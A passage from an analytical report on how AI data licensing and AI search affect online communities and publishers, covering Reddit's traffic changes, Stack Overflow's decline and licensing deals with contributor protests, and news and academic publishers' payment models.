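| General communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

The difference between the two changes is 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0% of the earlier level in general communities. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the extra comments came mainly from additional people. The largest communities gained about 10% and the second-smallest quarter gained 56%, perhaps because a summary can lead people to a small forum they would not have found in a list of links. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of new posts.

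More than a quarter of the 12.6 comes from the decline in adult communities. If those communities were shrinking for an unrelated reason, the true effect is smaller. Zhang and colleagues describe adult activity as roughly flat and argue that American age-verification laws didn't apply to Reddit, but adult activity fell by more than a tenth, which is not trivial compared with an estimated effect of 12%.

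Reddit was also growing fast. Fortune reported 47% more daily visitors in the third quarter of 2024 than a year earlier, and newcomers may have gone mostly to general communities regardless of what Google did. Because the study compares numbers of comments rather than percentage changes, even equal percentage growth in both groups would appear as a gain for the busier one. Some of the new commenters may also have come from ChatGPT, which began searching the web during the same period. Zhang and colleagues tested how sensitive their result is to such differences between the groups. The effect on comments stops being statistically significant if the groups drifted apart after August 2024 by more than 30% of their largest divergence beforehand, which is a small margin. An increase is still more likely than not, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 12.0%.

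As a check, they repeated the analysis treating Reddit's deal with Google as the key event, comparing the 30 days before with the 30 days after, and found no significant effect on comments. A month is too short for new rules to take hold, and the test would miss any change that affected general and adult communities alike. The result does suggest that users did not leave or join in large numbers when the license became public. Unsplash's photographers did react to its dataset, though their response took time to develop.

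Zhang and colleagues also examined which communities gained most. They used Google's Gemini model to classify each community from its name, title and description. A community was classed as factual if a visitor could get most of its value from the posts alone. The rest were classed as experience-based, meaning that people go there for opinions, advice and other people's stories. Experience-based communities gained 17.6 comments a day, against 7.7 for factual ones. The paper's explanation is that a summary can replace a page that gives the start time of a match, but a summary of a long argument about whether to move to Paris makes people want to read the argument itself.

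That is plausible, but the classification makes the gap look better established than it is. Communities where comments matter tend to start with more of them, so the same percentage increase produces a larger absolute gain. The factual communities also gained, though the theory might have implied a loss.

The study's next result is harder to attribute to other causes because it follows the same communities through a second change. On August 21, 2025, Google extended AI Mode to most of the world. This version of search lets people ask follow-up questions, so someone who wants more than a summary can get it without leaving Google. By the end of that year, the extra gain in experience-based communities had disappeared. The study estimates that their total gain, compared with having no AI search, fell from about 17 comments a day to fewer than 5, while that of factual communities fell from nearly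 8 to about 5.

The timing fits AI Mode well, since the effect had held steady from April to July. But ChatGPT's citations of Reddit collapsed only weeks later, in September 2025, and if ChatGPT also avoided adult communities, its change would look the same in these data. Huffman blames Google. In October 2026 he told investors that AI Mode doesn't send traffic to Reddit or, as far as he knew, to anyone else, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). He was also negotiating with Google at the time. AdExchanger reported that he had already told investors a year earlier, before AI Mode had been widely available for long, that AI search was "not a traffic driver today".

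### A different mix under the same rules

Suppose two communities each get 100 comments a day, one about living abroad and the other about visa rules. If Google's AI summaries add 17 daily comments to the first and 8 to the second, the first community's share of the combined comments rises from 50% to 52%. If Google then introduces a conversational search tool and the gains shrink to about 5 each, the share returns to 50%. Google has changed the mix twice by changing which searches end on its own page, even though the moderators' rules and Reddit's feed have stayed the same.

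Two percentage points is a small shift, but it could build up. Someone who gets the visa fee from a summary doesn't ask about it on Reddit, so nobody there answers, corrects the answer or adds that the fee went up last month. A person wondering whether they would be lonely in Lisbon may still ask. Over several years, such a forum would collect more personal stories and fewer checked facts. A developer that trained a model on its posts might wrongly conclude that people had become more interested in talking about themselves, when they had started taking their factual questions to AI.

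Licensing can contribute to this even though no contract requires it. The real-time feed that Google licensed should make its summaries more useful and so strengthen whatever effect they have on the forum. The usage-based price that Reddit wanted would also give the company a reason to promote the threads that AI products cite.

Reddit may be about to cut off many of these visitors. It planned to test a login-only version of the site in at least one market outside the United States before the end of 2026. EconoTimes reports that the company wants better recommendations, better advertising and more control over access to its data. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) also lists advertising and protection from AI scraping as reasons. Reddit acknowledged that it might lose users. AI developers' interests and casual readers' interests conflict more obviously here than in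 any of Reddit's other recent decisions, because a login wall that keeps scrapers out makes a license more valuable but also annoys people who only want a quick visit.

Putting Reddit behind a login might change who posts, though the rules on what people may post would stay the same. Many small communities seem to have gained commenters who found them through search. A woodworking forum would then get fewer posts from people who have just split a table leg, and a larger share from knowledgeable regulars who have discussed the subject many times before.

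## Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow opened to the public in 2008. Unlike Reddit, which accepts almost any kind of conversation, it spent most of its history accepting only programming questions that could have a right answer. Volunteers enforced that limit strictly, which made the archive unusually useful for training AI but also put off some potential contributors.

### How volunteers made the archive valuable

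A page on Stack Overflow has one question and often several answers. Other users vote the answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. The accepted answer may not have the highest score, because the asker accepts whatever solved the problem at the time, while people who find the page later keep voting. Stack Overflow gives a Populist badge to anyone whose answer scores more than twice as high as a popular accepted one. Stack Overflow (2026) counted 21 winners in February 2026 and explained that some of these answers replace outdated solutions.

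Users have had to earn the right to vote by gaining reputation points, which come mainly from other people liking their posts. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) gives thresholds of 15 points to upvote a post and 125 to downvote one. Experienced users can also vote to close questions that are unclear, off topic or duplicates, and closed questions cannot receive new answers. In one thirty-day experiment, Stack Overflow cut the number of votes needed to close a question from five to three and monitored whether voters still agreed on the reason.

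AI developers get content that Stack Overflow's users have already sorted, and the votes can double as preference data. Closing duplicates also kept out the kind of repetition that Demand Media paid for at eHow. Newcomers bore most of the burden. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met obstacles such as closure, a lack of response or unexplained negative scores.

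### The fall in new questions

The same article gives the latest counts from the site's public database.

| Period | New questions | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (the busiest year) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | |

People asked 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, fewer than 50 a day, down from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the counts for earlier years are probably somewhat low. In *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, huizhou92 found almost the same peak, 207,189, by accessing the site's data in a different way.

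Stack Overflow was already in decline when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline from about 2014, and annual questions fell 28% between 2020 and 2022. But ChatGPT clearly made the decline much steeper. The best early evidence comes from *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023), which compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less use for ChatGPT or less access to it. Two were about mathematics, which early ChatGPT did badly. The other two were the Russian Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

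Relative to those sites, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of about 16% in the first six months, and the gap reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. These figures combine questions and answers. The estimate for questions alone was 12% and less certain. Posts about popular languages such as Python and JavaScript fell more than the site's average, as one would expect if people were asking ChatGPT about the topics most common in its training data.

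The average post received about as many votes as before, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues infer that ChatGPT was replacing good posts as well as trivial ones. The inference is reasonable, but votes depend on a post's readership as well as its quality. If readership was shrinking, a steady average could mean that the remaining posts had improved.

### Who stopped answering

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) examined which users changed their behavior after ChatGPT's release. The study started with the 926,739 people who had posted in the year before the release and classified those with at least ten posts. "Consumers", whose posts were at least 80% questions, made up 1.2% of everyone who had posted, and "producers", whose posts were at least 80% answers, made up 2.2%. About 95% had posted too little to classify.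 The study then followed each group for another year and compared its weekly averages with the earlier trend.

| Immediate change at ChatGPT's release | Consumers | Producers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per user | −0.054 | no significant change |
| Answers per user | +0.175 | −0.216 |
| Share of answers that askers accepted | −2.0 points | +2.3 points |
| Similarity to ChatGPT's answers | +0.018 | almost none |

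At the start of the study, consumers averaged 1.10 answers and producers 3.76, so these changes are roughly +16% and −6%. For the last row, Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, answer 54,575 of the site's questions, then measured how close in meaning users' answers were to the model's.

The paper suggests that consumers, who had mostly asked questions, began answering them with ChatGPT's help, and that askers thought little of the results. The second claim is more convincing than the first. The number of consumers who answered at least one question fell from 7,308 before the release to 3,413 after it. Those who answered in both years wrote about as much as before, averaging 2.77 answers and then 2.75. Much of the rise in the overall average therefore came from occasional answerers dropping out. If the averages cover the whole of each year, consumers as a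 group wrote about two-fifths fewer answers.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that producers increasingly asked about new topics. After ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of producers' questions carried a tag that had not existed before, compared with 1.9% of consumers' questions. But both figures are from after the release, so they can't show that producers had changed.

The study's data end in November 2023, before Stack Overflow announced its first large licenses. A developer that licensed the site in 2024 therefore got a collection that ChatGPT had already altered. The people whose answers were most often accepted were writing less, and some of the other answers had probably come from ChatGPT.

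### The ban on AI-written answers and the moderators' strike

Stack Overflow had tried to prevent that. On December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, it banned AI-written answers because they were so often wrong. Kim and colleagues cite a later test that found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 of the site's questions. The ban's announcement earned a net score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 5,249, which according to Scholtz and colleagues is the highest ever on the forum where users discuss the company's policies.

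In June 2023, moderators went on strike over the ban's enforcement. Scholtz and colleagues write that the company had reversed the ban without consulting the moderators, although Kim and colleagues still treat it as a rule that users follow. The strikers stopped closing questions and handling reports of bad posts, and 125 moderators signed a letter explaining why. The number of closed questions dipped until the strike ended on August 2, so some questions that moderators would normally have closed probably stayed open.

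If Stack Overflow had been running the site for AI developers, it should have wanted the ban enforced as strictly as possible, because a developer gains little by paying for another model's output. Instead, the company relaxed enforcement less than a year before its first big licenses. It must have known its data was valuable, since in April 2023 its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had written that AI models were powerful partly because developers had trained them on Stack Overflow. Demand for training data is therefore a poor explanation for the policy that led to the strike.

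### The 2024 deals and the protest

Stack Overflow's *CEO update exploration and experimentation for bold evolution* (2025) names Google Cloud and OpenAI as its first two major data partners, both announced in spring 2024. OpenAI subscribes to OverflowAPI, which gives it continuous access to the site's public content. OpenAI can train models on this content and show it in ChatGPT with attribution. In return, Stack Overflow can use OpenAI's models to improve its own products.

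Some contributors tried to take their work back. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reports that users couldn't delete their posts but could edit them, so protesters defaced their answers. One person replaced several highly rated answers with a protest message. Within an hour, moderators had restored the answers and suspended the account for seven days. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* describes what may be the same case, involving a designer at the games company Epic. Scholtz and colleagues found one answer that had lost 1,192 characters and another that its author had filled with the letter h. The number of edits moderators reversed rose sharply around the time of the OpenAI announcement.

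Chandrasekar estimated that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds" of 100 million users, ABC News reported. That comparison makes the protest look smaller than it was, because most of those users only read the site. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that in the year before ChatGPT there were only about 20,000 producers, the group that wrote most regularly. If 200 people protested and all were producers, they would be 1% of that group. That is still a small minority, but the count leaves out anyone who left without protesting. Greenhalgh, in *digital labor and generative AI*, describes quitting the network over its use of unpaid work and its refusal to let contributors delete their own posts.

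### Why moderators restored the answers

Restoring the answers protected content that Stack Overflow had just licensed, but the site had barred people from removing useful answers long before that deal, so the deal may not be why it restored them. People who find a page through a search need the answer to be there, and other users may have edited it or built on it. Contributors had also agreed to terms that made their posts permanently available, under a license that lets anyone reuse them with credit.

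The restorations did little to preserve OpenAI's access to old text. During the protest, yagmoth555, a volunteer moderator on Stack Overflow's sister site Server Fault, pointed out that Stack Overflow had published copies of its whole archive (it has since moved to limit commercial use of its data) and that the Internet Archive also held most of the answers, so any developer could already get an answer from 2015. Defaced pages would have been a bigger problem for the live feed, especially if ChatGPT was going to cite them.

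The penalties are harder to explain by old rules alone. The same moderator wrote that staff had advised a 30-day suspension without warning for a first offense "for this event". The stated reason was that undoing the edits takes a long time when many people make them at once. That is plausible, since volunteers had to do much of the work, and the moderator also regarded the edits as vandalism. But the advice shows that the company was directly involved in the response. To tell whether the license made the response stricter, one would need to know how long moderators suspended people who defaced their answers for other reasons before 2024.

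Moderators would most likely have restored the answers even if Stack Overflow had never sold any data, and enforcing an existing rule isn't content shaping. The license caused the protest, and it may have made the company less patient with the protesters.

### What contributors objected to

Scholtz and colleagues followed the site's discussions from April 2023 to July 2025, focusing on reactions to four company announcements. All four had negative net scores. The two licensing deals scored lowest, with −1,065 for the OpenAI partnership and −459 for the Google partnership, compared with −216 for a ChatGPT integration and −131 for a survey of developers.

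The announcements drew 328 responses. The researchers closely read 81 of them, all by people with more than 1,000 reputation points, and sorted the complaints into five themes: attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation. Reactions were 98% negative on attribution and 99% negative on compensation. One contributor wrote, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free", in a comment with a net score of 107. Others objected that nobody had asked for their consent or given them a way to opt out.

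Those percentages describe people upset enough to respond to an announcement or vote on someone else's response, and the published sentiment figures leave out neutral reactions. The 56,117 views of the OpenAI announcement suggest that many more people read it and did neither. Still, the researchers chose established users, and a site like this depends on them. They also wanted fairly specific things (credit, a share of the money and a say), so the company could have offered some of them.

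Scholtz and colleagues do not claim that the deals caused people to leave, and the yearly counts are another reason for caution. Questions had already fallen by 41% in 2023, before either deal. The decline was faster afterwards, but AI models were also getting much better at programming. TechRadar's *Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival* reports University of Auckland research suggesting that some of the most skilled contributors left because they felt their effort went unrewarded while AI gave the same solutions faster. That complaint combines competition from AI with resentment at having helped to train it. Stack Overflow licensed everyone's posts together, so researchers have no control group like the one at Unsplash to separate the two.

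### Selling data for a blanket fee

In *Knowledge-as-a-service*, Stack Overflow explained that it sells data because advertising and software subscriptions were under pressure, and doing nothing would put the whole platform at risk. It also said the new business depends on people continuing to create relevant, high-quality and validated content. So the company had a strong motive to shape what people post, and had said what it thought AI developers value.

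The fees themselves give Stack Overflow only a delayed incentive to shape content. *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider* (Brandom, 2025) reports that AI labs pay a "blanket fee" to train on the public site. Chandrasekar would not give figures or name customers, but called the arrangements "very similar to the Reddit deals". Because the fee is flat, Stack Overflow's income need not fall during a contract when people ask fewer questions.

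Stack Overflow's data licenses could be difficult to renew. In 2024, when Google and OpenAI signed, the site received an average of 33,000 questions a month. A developer renewing in July 2026 would have been paying for about 4% of that number. PPC Land argues that new questions now have little value as a data product, and that the site's permissive license gives it much less bargaining power than Reddit has. The archive still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, but it is aging, and developers have had most of it for years.

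By the earlier formula, a site with few visitors could have good reason to make drastic changes for AI developers, because it has little reader revenue left to lose. Stack Overflow does not publish enough to show how its licensing revenue compares with its reader revenue.

### New kinds of questions, votes and badges

Stack Overflow has since changed several of its defining rules. On February 19, 2026, after a test with a smaller group, it began letting everyone ask open-ended questions, which invite recommendations and personal experience. Volunteers would previously have closed such questions. Stack Overflow explained the change without mentioning licensing, saying that real problems often need more than a single answer and that people should be able to ask without worrying about perfect formatting.

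Stack Overflow (2026) also did not mention licensing when it introduced a redesign of the site five days later. The announcement listed other changes from the previous year, including coding challenges and wider access to voting and comments. The company said its aim was to make room for every kind of technical conversation. In February it also added badges for people who win or write challenges. These user incentives are modest, given that the company's chief executive had said in 2023 that he wanted AI models to reward contributors.

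In a business update, Stack Overflow (2024) argued that most corporate customers won't rely on AI-generated code without human review, and that validated data sources are therefore crucial. But volunteers had been validating answers long before anyone paid for the data, and in 2026 the company began accepting questions that have no single right answer to validate.

Open-ended questions might still suit AI developers. Models can often work out why a program crashes, but they lack the experience of people who have spent years maintaining software written with a fashionable tool and regretted choosing it. However, an opinion question has no correct answer to accept, so developers lose one of the labels that made the archive so useful. Letting less experienced users vote has a similar drawback, because their votes are weaker evidence of whether code works. Stack Overflow had lost more than 90%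 of its questions, so it would probably have tried both changes even without AI customers.

Relaxing the rules has produced no visible recovery so far, unless the database counts open-ended questions separately. The site received 2,910 questions in January 2026, 1,076 in June and 1,442 in July. The chain from license fees to posts fails at its last step. Stack Overflow can change its rules, but people with a programming problem now have a quicker place to get help.

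The company's tools for businesses avoid this difficulty. Stack Internal, launched in November 2025, is a private version of the site where employees answer questions about their company's software. According to Brandom, it exports each answer to AI agents with its author, date, tags and a score for how far the agent should trust it. Jody Bailey, the chief technology officer, was particularly keen on letting agents post questions when they detect a gap. An AI system would then directly decide what people are asked to write, and those people would already be paid employees. Stack Overflow says the connection keeps all data within the customer's environment, so these answers don't add to the public archive that AI developers license.

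## News and academic publishers

News and academic publishers have more direct control over what they publish than Stack Overflow does, and a contract could give them a reason to use it. Stack Overflow relies on volunteers, who may not write what it wants even if it changes its rules. A news publisher pays its writers and assigns their stories, so it could respond to an AI buyer within days. An academic publisher rarely pays its authors much, but it decides how many of their papers to accept.

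### What three news contracts reward

In December 2025, Meta signed multi-year licenses with seven publishers to use their content for its language model, Llama. One was People Inc., the magazine company formerly called Dotdash Meredith. Its chief innovation officer, Jon Roberts, has described the license as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", Davies reports. Like any seller paid a flat fee, People Inc. gains nothing during the contract by changing what it publishes.

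In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. Flat fees are usually much smaller, and Digiday's *The pros and cons of different AI revenue models for publishers* put the reported range at $1 million to $5 million a year in 2025. People Inc. told investors that Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to the $52.7 million it earned from licensing and other sources in the third quarter of 2026. Because that figure combines several sources, outsiders can't tell how much People Inc. would lose if Meta didn't renew.

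Google's pilot program pays publishers for contributions to AI answers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that a page earns money only if it shapes the text while the model is writing. It earns nothing if Google only uses it to confirm a fact or adds a link to it afterwards. Suppose two newspapers report that a factory is closing. If the model writes its answer from the first report and checks the date against the second, only the first newspaper gets paid. Independent confirmation can cost a newsroom as much as the original story, but the program pays nothing for it.

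One publisher that joined the pilot early earns more than $1 million a year, a meaningful part of its revenue. A later entrant had collected about $50,000 to $60,000 by September 2026. Several small sites had received less than $1,000 over several months, and for some small and midsize sites, payments were less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. If one of those sites doubled its payment by rewriting its articles, losing 0.1% of its readers would cancel the gain.

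The publisher earning $1 million has a motive to adapt its content but little information about how, since payments change from month to month without explanation. Sites about niche subjects with committed readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more, possibly because few other pages answer the same questions. A publisher could act on that guess without knowing Google's formula.

According to Reuters Institute, the AI search company ProRata places a search tool on publishers' own sites and shares half the advertising revenue among publishers based on how much each contributed to each answer. In 2025, an executive described an earlier version to Digiday in which each citation earned a publisher up to 5% of the publishers' pool, so seven citations could earn 35%. Under that rule, a publisher could have gained by splitting one long guide into seven short pages if ProRata cited them all.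 Dividing the money by share of the answer removes most of that incentive.

### From archives to answers

When a developer buys an archive for training, it pays for work journalists have already done. The sale may help fund future reporting, but it gives the publisher no reason to favor one future story over another. Usage payments do give it a reason, because the publisher earns money each time an AI product relies on a particular page.

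The law is one reason for the move toward usage payments. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that a market for training data has formed slowly because a court might soon rule that developers can train on the data without paying. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the US Justice Department sided with AI companies on training, calling it fair use, an exception to copyright. But it conceded that an output that reconstructs and distributes an original work might not qualify. Developers therefore have more legal reason to pay for content that appears in their answers than for content used only in training.

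Large deals may also be running out. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thought in October that they were slowing down, but Condé Nast's license with Meta was disclosed a month later.

Publishers can also earn money from old work through retrieval. Digiday's *The Economist licenses its content to enterprise clients’ private LLMs* describes how The Economist and the Financial Times have opened their content, including archives, to companies that run private AI systems. An analyst who asks such a system about currency crises might get an answer based on an article from 1997. If licensees pay by use, the publisher has a reason to commission articles that will still be useful in thirty years, as well as today's news.

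Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, announced in February 2026, lets publishers set the terms on which AI developers can use their content in answers. Microsoft said it would pay publishers based on "delivered value", but had not decided how to measure it. In Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar contrasted a sports score with a source that a user needs for an important decision and can't easily replace. A developer might pay much more for the second. The pilot still used individually negotiated contracts. Publishers could also use the marketplace to deliver content under licenses they had already signed elsewhere.

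Microsoft's examples of valuable content include drug interactions, financial policies and advice on major purchases. The consultant David Buttle told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. If developers pay most for articles that help people buy things, the money will go to many of the same subjects that advertising paid for at Demand Media, and local politics could again earn very little. Developers do, however, have a strong reason to care about accuracy on medical and financial questions.

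On February 9, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon had told publishing executives it planned to launch its own AI content marketplace. According to Reuters' *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace, The Information reports* (2026), slides from Amazon's cloud division grouped the marketplace with its main AI tools. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon said it had "nothing specific to share".

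Per-crawl charges are the easiest payments for a publisher to check, because each one matches a request in its own logs. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, lets a site charge AI crawlers for each page, with a minimum price of a tenth of a cent. But Rijo points out that a crawler that keeps a copy pays only once, however many answers draw on it. In Davies's *AI payouts may be entering a new era*, Anthony Katsur of IAB Tech Lab, which sets standards for online advertising, says one crawl could hypothetically feed 10,000 queries. At Cloudflare's minimum price, the publisher would then earn a dollar for every 10 million answers.

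Charging per crawl rewards publishers for having many pages that crawlers want to fetch, so a publisher could split its articles into more pages or update them more often. AI companies could respond by crawling less, as Paul Bannister of Raptive expected. One publishing executive told Digiday they worried that fake content would flood TollBit, a marketplace that also charges crawlers, and undercut publishers with better material. TollBit replied that publishers can vary their rates. Publishers with better material can therefore charge more, but variable rates don't stop publishers of fake content from joining.

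Yahoo was the first company to buy the collective license sold by the Internet Licensing Collective, formerly the RSL Collective. Digiday reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to its revenue. The collective divides that fee among publishers according to use, so they compete for shares of one pool. If they all rewrote their articles to be easier for Yahoo's AI to use, their combined income would rise only if Yahoo's revenue did.

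| System | What triggers payment to a publisher | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pilot | A page shapes an AI answer | About 100 paid publishers in September 2026 |
| Microsoft's marketplace | An AI product gets value from licensed content | Expanding beyond its first publishers in February 2026, with pricing unsettled |
| Amazon's marketplace | Not announced | Reported as a plan in February 2026, apparently not launched since |
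| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | A crawler fetches a page | Closed test in November 2026, with no paying crawler named |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Yahoo's AI search uses a publisher's content | First licensee in November 2026 |

Cloudflare also has a Pay Per Use option. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compared it with the other systems in September.

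### Changes of format and advice about content

Publishers have started to change how they deliver articles to AI products. People Inc. is building feeds that supply AI agents with article text, bylines and publishing details. Roberts told Abu-Fadel (*People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents*, 2026) that 90% of an ordinary web page is "junk meant for a browser to read". Removing menus and advertising code makes an article easier for a program to use without changing what the journalist wrote.

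Ponsford (2026) reports in *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* that TIME earns revenue from a version of its website that AI bots can read but ordinary visitors can't see. Judging by the title, the money seems to come from advertisers rather than licensing. But a separate version for machines makes content shaping easier, because a publisher could reword articles for AI products without annoying readers, much as Shutterstock can sell blurred photographs to developers without showing them to designers.

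Advice to publishers to change their journalism is easier to find than documented cases of newsrooms changing it for an AI buyer. Buttle recommends more analysis, opinion and multimedia, more prominence for individual journalists and perhaps less plain reporting of events. He expects that AI systems that license newswires will meet the demand for basic facts. His advice is mainly a response to competition from AI, since it would move publishers toward work that people still want to read in full. A publisher that wanted usage payments might do the opposite and produce more of the facts that AI systems use in their answers.

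Microsoft's usage reports could make it easier for publishers to adapt their content. The reports will show where demand is highest, according to Technology Record's *New Microsoft platform lets publishers set terms for AI content use*. Kolar said publishers want this feedback partly to learn "what I need to do differently". The reports are much less specific than Adobe's request for 100 clips of farm animals, and Microsoft promises that publishers will keep their editorial independence. But an independent editor could still notice that articles about mortgages earn more than articles about the school board.

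Meta seems to fill gaps by licensing content from publishers that already cover what it lacks. As it takes its AI assistant, Muse, into new countries, people there will ask about local news and sports. Its licenses already cover News Corp's British titles and Le Monde in France. A publisher might expand into a subject or country to attract such a deal, but Meta's deals don't require publishers to expand.

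### How large news sites responded to generative AI

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) offers the best evidence on whether news sites started producing more text. It was first released in December 2025 and revised in April 2026, and covers 30 large sites, including CNN, ESPN and The New York Times. Its main study period runs from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews.

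Zhao and Berman measured page content by counting elements in the code of each site's pages, such as images, buttons and markers for articles. Because web design was changing everywhere, they compared the changes in these counts with those at the 100 largest retail sites.

| Page element | Change at news sites relative to retailers |
|---|---|
| Layout | +70% |
| Buttons, forms and other interactive elements | +68% |
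| Advertising and targeting technology | +50% |
| Images, video and other multimedia | +41%, not statistically significant |
| Article and section markers | −31%, weak evidence |

Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers had responded by mass-producing text. They interpret the results as a shift toward richer pages that AI can't easily copy. The increase in buttons and forms fits that interpretation, but the evidence on multimedia is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because they couldn't reliably distinguish the rate at which news sites added images and video from the rate at retailers. Growth in advertising technology also suggests that publishers were trying to earn more from each remaining visitor.

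The fall in article markers doesn't necessarily mean that journalists wrote less, because a web designer can remove the markers without changing the text. The study also counted web addresses saved by the Internet Archive. Addresses for text pages fell moderately, while those for images rose. This count could miss pages from publishers that block web archives, and three News Corp sites added rules for archival crawlers at about the time they blocked AI crawlers. Both measures are therefore stronger evidence against a flood of new articles than for a decline.

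Publishers' job advertisements for writers and editors fell more slowly than those for other roles, so their share of all advertisements rose. That increase doesn't show that newsrooms expanded, and advertisements don't measure how many people a publisher employed.

Blocking AI crawlers was the most common response. Of the 30 sites, 24 disallowed at least one in robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. Their traffic fell by about 7% over the next six weeks, compared with sites that hadn't blocked the crawlers. Data from a panel of human readers gave a similar estimate, though too imprecise to rule out no effect. The difference in traffic was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

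Zhao and Berman suggest that AI products mentioned the blocked sites less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. A 7% fall is surprisingly large for a period when AI products sent publishers very few readers directly. The result held up in several checks for coincidence, but with 30 sites, a few unusual ones could still affect it. If the effect is real, blocking reduces a publisher's readership in the short run, and publishers might accept that loss to gain a stronger position in licensing talks.

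The study did not measure licensing, and its main period ended before most of the usage payments described above began. Researchers could extend it by comparing publishers before and after they signed licenses, and checking whether those paid by usage changed the subjects they cover more than those paid flat fees. Publishers that sign deals tend to be larger, so the comparison would need to account for changes that large publishers were already making.

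### Academic publishers and the number of papers

Academic publishers were early to license their large archives. Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, told investors in 2024 that it expected AI agreements to bring in more than $75 million that year, with Microsoft's initial payment making up only a small part. Wiley reported AI licensing revenue of $23 million for its 2024 fiscal year and $40 million for 2025, a little over 2% of its total revenue. Wiley's first large deal paid for books it had already published.

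Many academics learned of the Taylor & Francis agreement from the news and objected that nobody had consulted them or let them opt out. Wiley offered no opt-out either. The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, also complained that publishers were signing such deals without asking authors. These objections are about consent and payment, a separate issue from whether the deals push journals to publish more.

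Licensing could push publishers to accept more papers if buyers paid more for a larger collection. But many journals already charge article fees, which authors or their universities pay to make a paper free to read. Suppose a publisher accepts 1,000 extra papers and charges $2,000 for each, collecting $2 million. If it also licenses a collection of 2 million papers for $40 million, and the license fee grows in proportion to the collection, the extra papers add $20,000 in licensing revenue, a hundredth of what the article fees bring in. Under a flat license, they would add nothing until renewal.

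Hindawi, a Wiley subsidiary that relied on article fees, retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, before Wiley reported its first AI revenue. This suggests that the pressure to publish in volume did not depend on demand from AI buyers.

A researcher could separate the effects of article fees and AI licensing by looking at which kinds of publications increased. Many journals that charge article fees publish under licenses that let anyone reuse the work with credit, so AI developers have less need to buy those papers, although they might pay for cleaner files. Growth driven by article fees should therefore appear mostly in open-access journals, while growth driven by AI licensing should appear more in books and subscription journals, begin after the deals, and be greatest in the subjects that developers want. Internal targets that mentioned dataset sales would be stronger evidence than these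 patterns.

### Whether developers will keep paying

Jonathan Woahn, writing for the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that payments for training data can't last. AI developers reuse a good dataset for several generations of models, so they have little reason to buy it twice. Chinese laboratories release competitive models trained on unlicensed material, which limits what Western developers will pay. Two American rulings in 2025 favored developers on training, though one excluded libraries of pirated books. Developers have also used most of the good public text, and Woahn expects them to buy small, specialized collections. He thinks competition between AI companies drove the early deals, which were funded by investors' money rather than profits.

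Woahn co-founded Cashmere, which helps publishers sell content for use in AI products, so he benefits if publishers turn from training to retrieval. His claim that developers can't afford to pay is the least convincing part of his argument, because he also says they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, including computing, and most license fees are small by comparison. His points about reuse and the law are much stronger, because even a developer with plenty of money has no reason to pay for content it already has and may legally use.

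The best reply is that AI products will keep needing content to answer questions, whatever happens to training. A model trained last year doesn't contain the result of last night's election, and a user may want to see the source. Woahn accepts this and expects recurring payments for retrieval. A stronger objection, which Pachal attributes to the media analyst Brian Morrissey, is that most content isn't unique enough to command a price, since an AI product needs only one good enchilada recipe, for example.

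Pachal answers that companies already pay for fresh web content. Data brokers such as Exa and Tavily collect pages and resell the information to AI companies, advertising agencies and investment firms. One estimate puts this market at about $1 billion. This is good evidence of demand, but the customers may be paying mostly for collection and delivery. They would have to pay publishers as well only if scraping became harder or illegal. Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licensing could give publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. That estimate comes from an economic model of the value of training data, and no developer has agreed to pay anything close to it.

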